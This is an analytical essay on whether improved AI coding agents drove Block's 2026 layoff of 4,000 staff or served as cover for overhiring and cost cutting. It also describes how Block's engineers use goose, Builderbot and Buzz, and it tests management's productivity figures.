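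Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason, missing from Lee's interviews, why the human part of the work should last. They describe software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. AI compresses the middle layer. They say the outer two resist automation and that better models alone will not change this. They also say there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of ability.

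This is a stronger position than Lee took in February, and his interviews are not enough to support it. If machines cannot take over the outer layers, the profession would survive, but it could still shrink. Anyone who shares the June view must also believe either that Block's explanation for its layoffs was mostly wrong or that few companies will be able to do what Block did.

### The reply that the human part is temporary

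Architecture, instructions and checking are all done at a computer, so Shumer and Citrini Research would ask why agents could not take them over too. Their best evidence is how much work agents have already taken over. Agents now run and debug code, which chatbots had left to programmers. In late 2025 Shumer was still correcting the agents' output, and by February the agents were testing the app themselves. Each time, people had kept a task because the models did it badly, and lost it when the models improved. Muller complained that his agent was reckless, but a later model may not have that fault.

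Some of the predicted dates were too early. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the creator of Claude Code thought the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year. With less than four weeks left in the year, many people still have that title. Job titles are also a poor test, because a company can rename its engineers and keep them all. The longer-term worry is harder to dismiss, and working programmers share it. Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, is not sure that the industry will survive another decade, and wonders whether supervising agents will provide a living.

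Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works better for some human tasks than for others. In the refund example, a more capable agent could have asked the reviewer's question, so the need for people to do this kind of checking looks temporary. But a more capable model would not settle whether to repay the customers who were a cent short, because that depends on what the company owes people and what it is willing to spend.

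Knowledge of the business is a less certain barrier. Tanmai Gopal, who runs the AI company PromptQL, told Fortune that 70% of tasks cannot be automated because the context around them changes too fast for AI to keep up, which makes people "context gatherers". But a company can record more of its context, as Dorsey and Botha are attempting to do with their "company world model".

Even if people must always decide what software should do, those people need not be programmers. A shop owner knows the shop's refund policy. If agents could reliably turn that knowledge into working software, the programmer's job would disappear even though people still made the decisions. This seems to me the most serious objection to Lee's view, because he interviewed programmers and their managers, who could already judge the code.

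Nine months and several models later, Willison (2026) thought programmers would still be necessary. In an episode of *Lenny's Podcast* recorded on 16 November, he said that typing out code was the only part of an engineer's job that was fading. Engineers still had to know what was possible, choose between trade-offs, and make software fast and secure. He had trouble imagining people without technical knowledge producing software good enough for others to use, rather than just for themselves.

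Willison's list is close to the one Lee made in February, which is some evidence that the human part of the work is not shrinking as quickly as Shumer expected. But Willison also said that he can work so fast with agents because of his engineering skills. If one experienced engineer can now do what used to take several, employers may value that engineer more but hire fewer engineers overall.

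## The sceptics' case: overhiring and cost cutting under an AI label

Lee's argument is about how agents affect programming in general, and it would hold even if they had little to do with the 4,000 job losses at Block. Several analysts and former employees thought other causes mattered more. In their view, which amounts to a charge of AI-washing, Block hired too many people during the pandemic, took too long to correct the mistake, and then presented an ordinary cost cut as the start of a new era.

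### Pandemic hiring

Block grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, according to Entrepreneur's *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* Some of that increase came from buying Afterpay in 2022. Cutting the workforce to just under 6,000 would reverse about three quarters of the increase.

Block was also slower than its peers to shrink again, according to *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Zachary Gunn, an analyst at the investment bank Financial Technology Partners, told Bloomberg that the cut had more to do with a business "bloated for so long" than with AI. Dan Dolev of the bank Mizuho thought the vast majority of the job losses probably had causes other than AI.

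Dorsey's own words support this view. In a note to staff in late 2023, which Fortune (2024) quotes, he wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced" that of its business and revenue. Companies can also make very deep cuts without coding agents. Elon Musk cut 80% of the staff at Twitter, Dorsey's other company, after buying it in 2022, and the site stayed online.

Dorsey replies that Block did overhire but had since fixed the problem. The headcount figures partly support him. Between September 2023 and the end of 2025, the workforce shrank by about 10% a year. Another year at that rate would have removed about 1,000 people, roughly the number at risk in the performance reviews of early February. Block cut four times as many, so if it was still correcting for overhiring, something must have made the correction much faster.

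### Pressure and reward from investors

Sceptics attribute the layoffs to Block's share price, which had fallen by roughly 40% since the beginning of 2025. Block had also told investors that it aimed to meet the "Rule of 40" in 2026, according to the financial research site Fintool, and a smaller payroll would help it do so. A company meets the rule if its percentage growth in gross profit plus its adjusted operating income as a percentage of gross profit is at least 40. Block's full-year score was 37 in 2025, and the forecast it published with the job cuts implied 44 for 2026.

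The cut added little to the growth half of that score. Fintool reports that at its November 2025 investor day, before the models that Jennings credits with changing everything, Block was already aiming for about $12 billion of gross profit in 2026. The February forecast was $12.2 billion. Management therefore expected almost the same growth with 10,000 people as with 6,000, and the cut mainly raised the profit margin.

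Josh Bersin, a human resources analyst, also suspected a push for efficiency. In *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether*, he argues that Block has less than half the gross margin of Visa, Mastercard and Shopify. But bitcoin distorts the comparison, because Block counts the full price of the bitcoin it sells as revenue. Block's gross profit was 43% of revenue in 2025, or 63% without the bitcoin business.

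Block's shares closed 16.8% higher after the announcement, recovering only about a quarter of what they had lost since the start of 2025. A chief executive can appear to have foresight by saying that AI has changed how companies work, instead of admitting the mistake of hiring too many people. Aaron Zamost, head of communications at Dorsey's company from 2015 to 2020, argued in a New York Times essay that Dorsey wanted to prove his AI credentials.

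This establishes a motive but not much more. Block's shares would probably have risen on the job cuts alone, and other chief executives have avoided the AI explanation. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts that the company's decision to cut jobs in 2025 was "not even really AI-driven". Block's announcement also failed to persuade Brett Horn of the research firm Morningstar, who kept his estimate of the company's value at $83 a share and called the long-term effect of the cuts uncertain (Estrada, 2026, *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*).

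### What current and former staff said

Zamost based part of his essay on conversations with former colleagues, who told him that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. These changes looked to him like "standard prioritization and cost management". Tangermann quotes him in *Jack Dorsey Isn’t Telling the Real Story About Block’s AI Layoffs* as saying that AI could not handle all the roles he had heard about. Jason Karsh, another former employee, called the layoffs "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume".

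Dorsey's account doesn't easily explain the cuts to policy and diversity jobs, because coding agents don't lobby regulators and nobody at Block has explained how AI took over this work. But there can't have been many such jobs among the 4,000 cut. Zamost also left Block in 2020, so he didn't see first-hand how it used agents, and he was less certain than the headlines about his essay suggested. He wrote that nobody, including Block, knew whether AI explained the cut. He also wrote that Dorsey had a habit of betting heavily on early signals, which suggests that Dorsey believes his own explanation.

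Naoko Takeda, a data scientist still at Block when the cuts came, wrote on LinkedIn that the company offered her a 75% pay rise to stay, or 90% with a one-time bonus, and that she refused and left, according to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’*. Gizmodo inferred that Block might save little on payroll if others had similar offers. If all the remaining staff, 59% of the original number, had received a 75% rise, payroll would have been 3% higher than before the cuts. But Block later projected annual savings of $800 million to $900 million from the restructuring, according to Baller Alert, so offers this large must have been rare.

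Her story shows how badly Block needed some of the people it kept. If agents let one data scientist do the work of several, that person is worth far more to the company. But a company that had laid off too many people would also pay a lot to keep someone from resigning.

Debbie O'Brien's case doesn't fit either side's account well. Block hired her in the new year, only weeks before the cut, to help developers work with agents, and she worked on goose. A company that had long planned to shed surplus staff would have been unlikely to recruit her then, which suggests that Block made the decision quickly. But one might also have expected a company reorganising around agents to keep her. She didn't accuse Block of inventing its reason, and described the cut as a "light switch" decision about survival that other companies might soon face.

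Bersin cites a Business Insider article based on interviews with seven employees, none of whom could say exactly how the planned transformation would work. This is weak evidence about the tools, since executives had drawn up the new structure in private, but it suggests that Block cut the jobs before most of its staff had seen a working replacement for the old organisation.

### Which jobs went

Jennings answered the charge of bloat on The a16z Show. He said that if Block had been clearing out "cruft and bloat", operational teams would have lost the most people. Software development lost the most, and he argued that no company would cut so deeply there unless AI tools had fundamentally changed how it built software.

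The argument is reasonable, because a company that still needed people to write its code by hand would be taking an enormous risk by laying them off. The pattern also fits what agents could do in early 2026, when they were much better at programming than at selling card readers.

But the argument assumes that the surplus was in operations. Dorsey blamed the overhiring partly on the separate structures for Square and Cash App, which probably duplicated developers as well as operational staff. A company still removing duplication left after the 2024 merger would then cut developers even if it had no AI agents. Cutting them would also save more, because engineers are expensive. The median wage in Block's recent applications for skilled-worker visas, most often for software engineers, was $209,618, according to WARNTracker's *47 WARN Layoff Notices for Block from Jan 2024 to Apr 2026*.

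Public records don't show how many of the people Block laid off were engineers. Block's annual report breaks down its 10,205 employees only by location, with 2,472 outside the United States. US employers must also notify state governments of many large layoffs. WARNTracker, which collects these notices, lists two from Block dated 26 February 2026, covering 83 people in Arizona and 61 in Colorado. Those 144 people are less than 4% of those laid off, and the listings don't give their job titles. A second collection of state filings, US WARN layoff notices, lists the same two notices on its *Block* page and none since.

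The notices probably miss so many people because the federal rules count layoffs by work site, which works poorly for a company whose staff mostly work from home. There appears to be no public count of the engineers Block cut, so the best evidence available is a statement by Jennings, one of the executives who planned the cuts, that they were deepest in development.

### Gross profit per employee

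Ahuja answered the charge of bloat with "Look at the data," and cited gross profit per employee to Estrada. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while the workforce grew to 13,000. It rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its forecast.

The last step sounds the most impressive but is the weakest evidence. Dividing $10.36 billion by about 10,000 people gives $1.04 million each for 2025. Dividing the forecast $12.2 billion by about 6,000 gives $2.03 million, which is 1.96 times as much. That increase is the product of two factors:

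- gross profit grows by a factor of 1.18
- the same gross profit is divided among fewer people, which multiplies the figure by 1.67

Because the factors multiply, a fair comparison uses their logarithms, which add. The logarithms are 0.16 for growth and 0.51 for the smaller workforce, so the cut accounts for about three quarters of the increase. Any company that lays off 40% of its staff can report a similar figure the same day. A writer who apparently once worked at Square recalls in *In Retrospect* that managers there were watching revenue per employee before the company went public in 2015, and suspects that cutting staff was the easier way to improve it.

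The measure is still useful, because if Block needed the 4,000 people, gross profit should eventually suffer and the figure should fall short of $2 million. Reaching the target would show that Block could manage without them, but not why, because the result would be the same whether agents had taken over their work or they had never had enough to do. A shortfall could also take years to appear, since existing customers would keep paying by card and borrowing even if nobody were building new features.

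The earlier rise deserves more credit. The table uses the same method for the period before the cut, with quarterly gross profit and end-of-quarter headcount.

| Period | Gross profit per employee | Factor from growth | Factor from fewer people | Share due to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.92 times | 1.51 | 1.27 | 63% |
| 2025 to the 2026 forecast | 1.96 times | 1.18 | 1.67 | 24% |

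A comparison with 2019 supports Ahuja's claim that Block was no longer unusually bloated by 2025. If each employee had brought in only as much as in 2019, Block would have needed nearly 21,000 people to earn what it did in 2025.

The year 2019 may not be the right standard. A software company can write a program once and sell it to any number of customers, so its gross profit per employee should rise as it grows. Block's stayed flat while its workforce tripled, which is consistent with overhiring. The executives also disagree about how Block compared with its peers. Jennings ranked it near the middle until 2024 and in roughly the second fifth in 2025. Dorsey told Wired that Block was "already ahead of all of our peers" before the cut.

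Coding agents can't have caused most of the earlier rise, because by Jennings's own account they became good at existing code only in December 2025. Lending was a much larger factor. According to Block's shareholder letter, gross profit was $561 million higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and $384 million of this increase, or 68%, came from the division that includes Cash App's loans. Lending more money to existing customers takes capital and a good model of who will repay, but not many more programmers.

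Gross profit also makes a lender look more profitable than it is, because Block deducts losses on bad loans after calculating gross profit. Block's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports losses of $500 million on transactions, loans and other money owed by consumers for the first quarter of 2026, compared with $170 million a year earlier. Block changed how it classifies many of its loans between those quarters, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Still, a company can raise its gross profit per employee by lending more, before it knows how much of the money will be repaid.

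### Cause, enabling condition or excuse

AI could have played one of three roles in the cut. It was the cause if Block would have kept most of the 4,000 people had coding agents not improved. It was an enabling condition if Block wanted to shrink anyway and agents gave it the confidence to go much further and faster. It was an excuse if Block would have made much the same cut without agents.

The timing is the best public evidence that AI was more than an excuse for the layoffs. Block went from a cut of up to 10% to one of 40% within three weeks of the release of new AI models on 5 February, and its overstaffing did not suddenly get worse in those weeks. But AI also became a more persuasive excuse during that time, as Shumer's essay and then the Citrini scenario spread, so the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears.

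Block's planning documents from December to February would be far more informative. They would support AI as the cause if they showed that managers tested small squads with agents against full teams before choosing the new headcount. They would support the sceptics if they showed that managers started from a profit margin and worked back to the number of jobs. Ahuja and Jennings deny that the plan started from a financial target, but Block has not published the documents.

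A list of the eliminated jobs, matched to how much each team had used agents, would also help show whether AI caused the layoffs. If it did, teams whose agents already did most of the coding should have lost the most people. If AI was an excuse, the cuts should have fallen mainly on duplicate teams and abandoned projects, whether or not those teams used agents. Later hiring would also be evidence, because a company that refills the same jobs a year later, perhaps in cheaper countries, either used AI as an excuse or overestimated what it could do.

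Cutting jobs because of a sincere belief about AI, even a wrong one, is easy to confuse with AI-washing, which uses AI as a cover. Samuel Dahan, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, used the term for Block's cut in HR Reporter's *‘I don’t buy it... it's AI-washing’*, although he attributed the decision more to economic forces and beliefs than to data. A survey of executives published in Harvard Business Review and cited by The Star found that companies made almost all layoffs attributed to AI in anticipation of gains that had not arrived. Dorsey's letter to staff fits that finding, since it focuses more on what AI would change than on jobs it had already replaced.

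Kristina McElheran, who studies management at the University of Toronto, defended this kind of bet, telling Bloomberg that a company may need to do something big and irreversible before everyone accepts a new direction. In its annual report, Block warned investors that the AI tools "may not perform as expected" and that departing staff could take with them knowledge the company needed.

On the available evidence, AI most likely helped make the layoffs possible. Overhiring and the merger of Square and Cash App had left room for cuts, probably including some in development, and investors wanted higher margins. But those pressures had existed for at least a year and produced cuts of about 1,000 people at a time. The arrival of much better coding agents is the most plausible reason management was willing to cut 4,000.

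## How Block's engineers work with goose and Builderbot

Many of Block's engineers were giving coding agents serious work before February 2026, as we would expect if better agents made management willing to cut 4,000 jobs. Some engineers had gone much further than others. The fullest account comes from Angie Jones, who led AI enablement at Block and spent much of 2025 trying to turn heavy use of AI into faster releases. She has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that now hosts goose. Jones had reason to present her own programme well, but she is frank about what went wrong.

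### goose and the Model Context Protocol

goose began as a side project. Jones told the HangarDX podcast that Brad Axen, a machine-learning engineer, wanted a program to do chores such as setting up a computer for a new piece of work. This was hard at first, because models had no built-in way to request a tool, and became much easier when OpenAI released models that did. Axen's colleagues then wanted goose to work with the other programs they used, and someone had to write separate code for each connection.

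Axen and a few others began sketching a standard for these connections and sent it to Anthropic, which replied that it was already working on one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Block became a launch partner, rebuilt goose around MCP and released goose to the public in January 2025. Block now says it co-developed MCP with Anthropic. That slightly overstates Block's role if Jones is right that Anthropic already had a specification to show them, though Block did contribute to it early on.

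With MCP, each tool has a small program, called an MCP server, that describes what the tool can do and carries out requests. Any agent harness that follows the standard can use the server. A company with five harnesses and 60 tools needs only 60 servers, where it might otherwise need 300 connections. Block's staff built more than 60 servers in about a week and later doubled the number. Two people have to approve each new server, one who knows MCP well and one from the security team.

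Dhanji Prasanna, Block's chief technology officer at the time, described goose in *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast episode. He compared a language model to "a brain in a jar" and said goose gives it arms and legs.

Suppose an engineer asks goose to fix a bug described in a ticket, an entry in the team's list of work. goose first uses a model to identify which MCP servers the job requires, because the descriptions of all the available tools would take up too much of what the model can read at once. It then sends the request and the relevant tool descriptions to the model the engineer has chosen, and the usual agent loop begins. When the model requests the ticket, for example, goose fetches it through the right server.

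Engineers can set goose to ask before doing anything destructive or let it run on its own. Either way, it has the same access as the person using it, so a salesperson's goose can't open the finance department's files. A version called Headless goose runs in continuous integration (CI) and tries to fix security flaws as soon as the security team reports them. A person must read and approve each fix.

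Prasanna also said that in 2025 agents were better at small tools such as dashboards than at large changes to a ten-million-line program, and that Block's engineers still wrote much of their code by hand because the company's older systems were so complex. This supports Jennings's claim that agents struggled with existing code until the end of the year.

### Heavy use without faster releases

In her conference talk *Building an AI Native Engineering Org*, Jones (2026) said that about 90% of Block's 3,500 engineers were regularly generating code with AI within a couple of months. But Dorsey was convinced that they weren't using it, because nothing was reaching customers any faster. Jones had the usage data and the bills from the AI companies to prove that they were, but she found that Dorsey was right that releases hadn't sped up.

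By August 2025, Dorsey was telling analysts that nearly everyone in the company used goose, according to American Banker's *How 'goose' is adding juice to Block's earnings*. Prasanna said that engineers reported saving eight to ten hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them produce 25% to 33% more. Jones's experience is a reason to treat such reports with caution, since people may overestimate the hours they save or spend them on work that doesn't lead to an earlier release.

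Writing code is also only one step in releasing a feature. If a feature takes 20 working days and four are spent writing code, halving the coding time brings the release forward by only two days. Jones (2026) made this point with a slide that read "Code is not the bottleneck" in *Building an Autonomous Engineering Org*, a later version of the talk.

Jones therefore stopped measuring how many engineers used AI and looked at what they used it for. She described six stages, partly inspired by an essay by the programmer Steve Yegge.

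| Stage | Name | How the engineer works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unengaged | Doesn't use AI at work |
| 1 | Assisted | Accepts autocomplete suggestions |
| 2 | Conversational | Chats with an agent, but doesn't use it to produce pull requests |
| 3 | Directed | Gives tasks to an agent and reviews the results |
| 4 | Parallel | Runs several agents at once |
| 5 | Autonomous | Hands over complete tasks and gets back work that is ready to ship, with little guidance |

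In mid-2025, most of Block's engineers were between stages 1 and 2. They counted towards the 90% but still did nearly all the work of a pull request themselves.

### Fifty champions

Jones doubted that 3,500 people would each work out how to use agents well. The best methods changed with every new model, many engineers were tired of hearing about AI, and pressure from management had put some of them off. She assumed that about 1% would invent new methods, 9% would adjust them and the rest would use whatever was available, so she concentrated on the 1%.

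Jones spent a week asking managers and senior engineers for names, then picked 50 people to give 30% of their time to the project, the equivalent of 15 full-time engineers. They came from the teams with the most important code, and she told HangarDX that their work would affect about 60% of the company's repositories. She wanted people who would investigate when an agent failed instead of giving up on it.

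The champions first worked on the repositories. By mid-2025 a model could write a feature, but it often didn't follow the conventions of the surrounding code, so engineers didn't trust it with much. A new employee would pick up these conventions from colleagues over several months, but an agent starts each session without them, so the champions wrote them down in files that it reads before working.

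Context files describe how a repository is organised and how to build and test the program. Rules files list what an agent must and must not do. In the split-bill example, a rule that a refund must never exceed the original card charge might have prevented the agent's first failed attempt. The champions also added reusable instructions for common jobs, an AI code reviewer given the team's priorities, and labels for pull requests that AI had helped to write.

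In an article on Block's engineering blog, Jones describes how this works in one of the company's largest repositories, which has more than 40,000 code files, 30,000 test files and 650 separate services. General rules at the top level apply everywhere. Each service adds its own rules, such as how to change a database safely, and an agent reads only the ones for the part it is working on. Teams could choose their own tools and rules, because what suited web developers often didn't suit phone app developers.

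For complicated jobs, the champions split the work into three sessions. In the first, the agent studied the relevant code and wrote down what it found. In the second, it started afresh from those notes and wrote a detailed plan, which it carried out in the third. Starting each session without the clutter of the previous one helped keep the agent on task.

### Delegation from Slack and the ticket list

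The prepared repositories made agents more reliable, but even the champions still checked every small step. Few other engineers delegated work to agents at all. Jones responded by letting people call on an agent where they already received work, in the ticket systems and in Slack, Block's chat program.

In one case, a developer wrote in Slack that a product might have a bug, and a second developer hadn't noticed one. A third tagged goose and asked it to look. goose read the conversation, searched the repository, confirmed the bug and suggested three ways to fix it. The developers chose the first, and goose opened a pull request. All this took five minutes.

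Another team planned three weeks of work, assigned the simple tickets to goose, and kept the harder and riskier ones. The team finished everything after one week, took on more work, and ran out again. The result is impressive, but this seems to have been the first team to try the method, and goose's tasks were chosen because they were easy. It shows what agents could do in late 2025 under good conditions, but is weak evidence about the average team.

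Three months after the champions programme began, Jones reported that:

- AI-authored code was up 69%
- the time that engineers said they saved was up 37%
- the number of automated pull requests had risen 21-fold

All three figures are hard to interpret because she didn't give the starting values. A 69% rise could take AI's share of the code from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 85%. If engineers began by saving eight hours a week, a 37% rise would mean three more hours. A 21-fold increase could mean going from ten automated pull requests a week to 210, in a company that was probably merging thousands. None of the figures measures how quickly features reached customers, which Dorsey had complained about.

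The timing of the gains is more informative, because they came mostly or entirely before the models that Jennings credited with the "binary change" of December. Jones's written account dates the programme to August 2025, so the three months ended in November, and her talk suggests it started even earlier. Better models mattered, but Block had already done much of the work of making its code usable by agents, which helps explain why some engineers could take advantage of the new models at once.

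### What broke next

Once engineers could delegate a task to an agent, they could easily run several at a time. They began producing three or four times as many pull requests, according to Jones, and then waited for colleagues to review them. Reviewers had already been struggling to keep up.

Block already had AI code reviewers, but many teams had switched them off because their comments were poor. The reviewers became useful with better models and the champions' rules files. Block settled on OpenAI's Codex, which lists the problems in a pull request. A second agent then automatically adds fixes before a person looks at it. Complaints about sloppy machine-written code died down, but Jones still told her audience that review was "not a solved problem".

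The agents also interfered with one another on the same machine, and laptops ran short of memory, processing power and battery. Block moved the agents to cloud workstations, where each has its own isolated copy of the environment. Engineers were soon running four or five agents at a time.

The remaining problem was that an agent working in one repository had no information about the others. Square, Cash App and Afterpay had built their software separately for years, and a feature that linked two of them could require changes in many places. Block therefore built a machine-readable map of its 25,000 repositories, showing every service and how they connect. Jones calls this a "company world model". Dorsey and Botha use the same phrase for a much more ambitious system that would also track people, plans and decisions. Only the map of the code demonstrably existed before the layoffs.

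In her talk, Jones said that Block had reached stage 5. Her article from early 2026 describes more uneven use of AI. About 95% of engineers used it regularly. The largest group ran a single agent, the second largest ran three to five in parallel, and a small group was building a system to coordinate multiple agents. She noted a clear gap between the champions and everyone else, and hoped most engineers would manage several agents through such a system by the end of 2026.

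A few weeks before the layoffs, the person in charge of the change expected it to take most of another year. Management reorganised all of development around a way of working that only a minority of engineers had mastered. The layoffs may have quickly raised that share, either because the remaining engineers had to adapt or because Block kept those who already had.

Jones said that the day before the layoffs she had felt proud of what she had built. Afterwards she wondered, "Did I do this?" She knew the tools as well as anyone and thought it possible that they had led to her colleagues losing their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI at Block was only a story for investors. She didn't claim that the tools had caused the layoffs, and her question isn't evidence that they did.

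### From a Slack message to a merged change

The coordinating system became Builderbot, which Block (2026) described publicly on 17 June. It is built on goose and directs several agents at once. An engineer on Cash App can use it to change a Square service they have never worked on, because Builderbot can look up how that service is built. Anyone at the company, including people who don't program, can ask it to make a change.

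If a support worker had noticed the missing cent in the split-bill example, the fix would go roughly like this:

1. The support worker tags Builderbot in Slack and describes the problem in a sentence or two. An engineer could also assign it a ticket.
2. Builderbot searches the code for the services involved and works out a plan. People in the conversation can watch and correct it.
3. Its agents write the change on a separate branch, a copy of the code that doesn't affect the live product, and open a pull request.
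4. If the change fails CI, Builderbot reads the error and tries again.
5. Other agents review the pull request, and Builderbot responds to what they find.
6. A person decides whether the change goes into the live product.

Block's *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence* explains the fifth step. The engineers responsible for each part of the code write short lists of things to check, such as the security rules for handling card payments. Each list goes to a separate agent, so that each agent has only one concern, and the agents work in parallel. Other checks apply to the whole company. Builderbot combines the results into one report for the human reviewer. It also reads reports of past failures and proposes new checks, which people approve or reject. For example, if a partial refund had once caused a failure, a check for it could become permanent.

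Engineers can run the same review on their own machines before they open a pull request. Block is also giving all its repositories the same basic commands for formatting and testing, so an agent doesn't have to work out how each one works.

Builderbot can read code and system settings, but not customer data. It could therefore repair the refund calculation, but a person would have to find the customers whose refunds were a cent short.

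### What Builderbot's figures imply

In June, Block said that Builderbot carried out more than 200,000 operations a day and merged about 1,500 pull requests a week, or about 15% of all changes to production code, the code that runs its live products. By those figures, Block was making about 10,000 such changes a week.

Over a five-day week, Builderbot would carry out a million operations, or about 670 for each merged pull request. If it is as busy at weekends, it would carry out 1.4 million, or about 930 for each. Block doesn't define an operation, but it is presumably something like reading a file, running a search or starting a test.

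The number per change is probably well below this, because Builderbot also answers questions, reviews other people's code and makes changes that nobody merges. In the first two weeks of April, it and other AI tools reviewed more than 90% of proposed production changes, according to Block's first-quarter shareholder letter. If Builderbot's operations were spread evenly over all 10,000 weekly changes, there would be 100 to 140 per change. Either way, Builderbot does a lot of looking and testing for every change that reaches customers.

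The 15% counts only changes that Builderbot makes almost entirely on its own, with a person making only the final decision, so it is not the share of Block's code that AI writes. If an engineer directs Claude Code and then opens a pull request, that change falls into the other 85%, even if the agent wrote every line. According to Dorsey's second-quarter letter, which Pulse 2.0 quotes, agents "helped write and review" almost every change to production code in June.

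The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Neither gives the share of code written by AI. "Helped write" in Dorsey's figure could cover anything from a suggested line to a whole feature. Both figures count changes rather than lines, so a one-word correction can count as much as a new lending product, and Builderbot probably gets more of the small changes.

Block had already reported both the 200,000 operations and the 15% in its shareholder letter, as figures for early April. It may have reused them in June, or Builderbot's share may have stayed level for two months, which would be surprising for a tool that was supposed to be improving every week.

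### Testing the 40% figure

In February, management supported the cut with a figure for output per engineer. Ahuja told investors on Block's earnings call that production code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40% since September 2025. This figure does not measure Builderbot's share. Fortune (2026) described it as a 40% jump in "developer productivity", which is a much broader claim.

A 40% rise in output per engineer would justify cutting 29% of the engineers. A 40% cut requires a 67% rise, because the 60 engineers left out of every 100 must each do the work of 1.67. The same calculation can be applied to management's other claims.

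| Claim or condition | Output per engineer compared with before | Engineers needed to match the former output of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise reported in February 2026 | 1.4 times | 71 |
| Rise needed for a 40% cut | 1.67 times | 60 |
| Moneybot: 4 people in place of 15 | 3.75 times | 27 |
| Typical squad: 3 people in place of 14 | 4.7 times | 21 |
| Lower end of Jennings's range | 10 times | 10 |
| Upper end of Jennings's range | 100 times | 1 |

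If each engineer had produced 100 times as much, Block could have replaced its 3,500 engineers with 35. Even the squad examples are far above the company's February average.

Given Jones's account, one would expect a large gap between the best teams and the average. If a fifth of the engineers had tripled their output and the others hadn't changed, the average would have risen by 40%. Management may have looked at its best teams and bet that everyone could soon work the same way.

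The amount of code shipped is also a poor measure of what engineers achieve. The champions used agents to translate programs into other programming languages and to make major upgrades. Such projects can change thousands of files without giving customers anything new. They may well be worth doing, especially if they were too expensive before, but they inflate the figure. The figure is also inflated when an agent writes 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100.

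Block's developer-experience team wrote in an earlier DX article, *Accelerating engineering velocity at Block*, that "no single metric" can convey engineering velocity. The team also tracked quality, the effect on the business and how engineers felt about their work, but management gave investors only the figure for code.

### The figures since the cut

By mid-April, production code changes per engineer were more than 2.5 times their January level. This isn't a continuation of the 40% figure, because it counts changes instead of code, starts in January instead of September, and covers a period that includes the layoffs. The increase appears far larger than the cut required, since 40 engineers could then make as many changes as 100 had before.

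Layoffs can raise the average number of changes per engineer without anyone working faster. Suppose half the engineers had been making 80% of the changes. If Block dismissed the other half, the average would rise by 60%. Longer hours would raise it further.

The total number of changes is a better test, and the average allows a rough estimate. Suppose 100 engineers made 100 changes in January. If Block kept 60 of them and each made 2.5, the total rose to 150. If it kept 50, the total rose to 125, and if it kept 40, the total stayed at 100. Block hasn't published how many engineers it kept, but if it cut less than 60% of them, the smaller staff was making more changes than the larger one had. Choosing whom to keep can't explain that increase. Agents probably can, although engineers could also have split their work into smaller pieces.

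Block also reported a lower rate of incidents after production code changes. An incident is a fault serious enough to need an urgent response. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was more than 40% lower than in the previous quarter and more than 70% lower than a year earlier. Block credited its AI tools and a wider effort to improve reliability.

This is good evidence that the extra changes weren't simply careless. But the rate per change also depends on the number of changes. If engineers split the same work into 2.5 times as many changes and caused the same number of incidents, the rate would fall by 60%. The total number of incidents, or how many minutes customers were unable to pay, would settle the question.

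The reported increase in code changes per engineer seems to have levelled off after April. In August, PYMNTS's *Block’s AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results* put it at 150%, which is the same as 2.5 times. Block may have rounded the figure or reused an old one. Engineers may also have got most of the benefit within a few months and then been held back by something else, such as review or deciding what to build.

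The number of features shipped is a more direct measure of what Dorsey originally complained about. Square shipped 130 in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to VectorShift's summary of the second-quarter results. In that earlier period, Jones was looking into why AI hadn't sped anything up. Block decides what counts as a feature, and many small features may be worth less to a shop owner than fewer large ones. Even so, a threefold increase with a smaller staff is the strongest sign so far that the extra code is reaching customers.

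Axen, who now heads AI capabilities, traced some of these features to a list of requests that Square sellers had been waiting on for months. Square's engineers shipped them in days, with Builderbot doing the repetitive parts while the engineers made the product decisions. Backlogs like this suit agents well because the company already knows what to build. But they run out, so the pace may be hard to sustain.

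### Buzz

On 21 July 2026 Block released Buzz, a free, open-source workspace where people and agents share channels. It combines chat with code storage and works with Claude Code, Codex, goose and other agents. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that Dorsey wanted to reduce the company's dependence on Slack and on GitHub, the website where many companies keep their code.

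The engineers who built it write in Block's *Buzz!* that "agents made individual work faster and teamwork slower". Each person had been working with an agent in a private window, then copying its output into Slack and the replies back to the agent. Whenever one person took over from another, someone had to explain again what had happened. Dorsey expected smaller teams to need less coordination, but in this case using agents created additional coordination work.

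In Buzz, a team can open a channel for one bug or feature and keep the discussion, the code, the test results and the final decision there. One of the engineers often has an expensive, capable model direct a group of cheaper ones, which research, write, test and review at the same time. People can step in while the models work. The channel also keeps the failed attempts, so an engineer can see six months later why the team rejected the obvious fix.

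Buzz also changes how agents get access. The original goose acted under its user's name and permissions, which Prasanna had presented as a safeguard because it limited the damage an agent could do. The Buzz engineers call it dangerous to lend agents one's own credentials, partly because colleagues can't tell who did what. Each agent in Buzz has its own cryptographic key, a secret code that it uses to sign its work. The owner authorises the agent to do certain things and can withdraw that permission without changing their own identity.

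Code storage also needed a new design. A group of agents can make as many changes in an afternoon as people make in months, many of them at the same moment. Buzz saves the new files first, then updates a single pointer to the current version, but only if the pointer hasn't changed in the meantime. Without this check, one agent could silently overwrite another's work.

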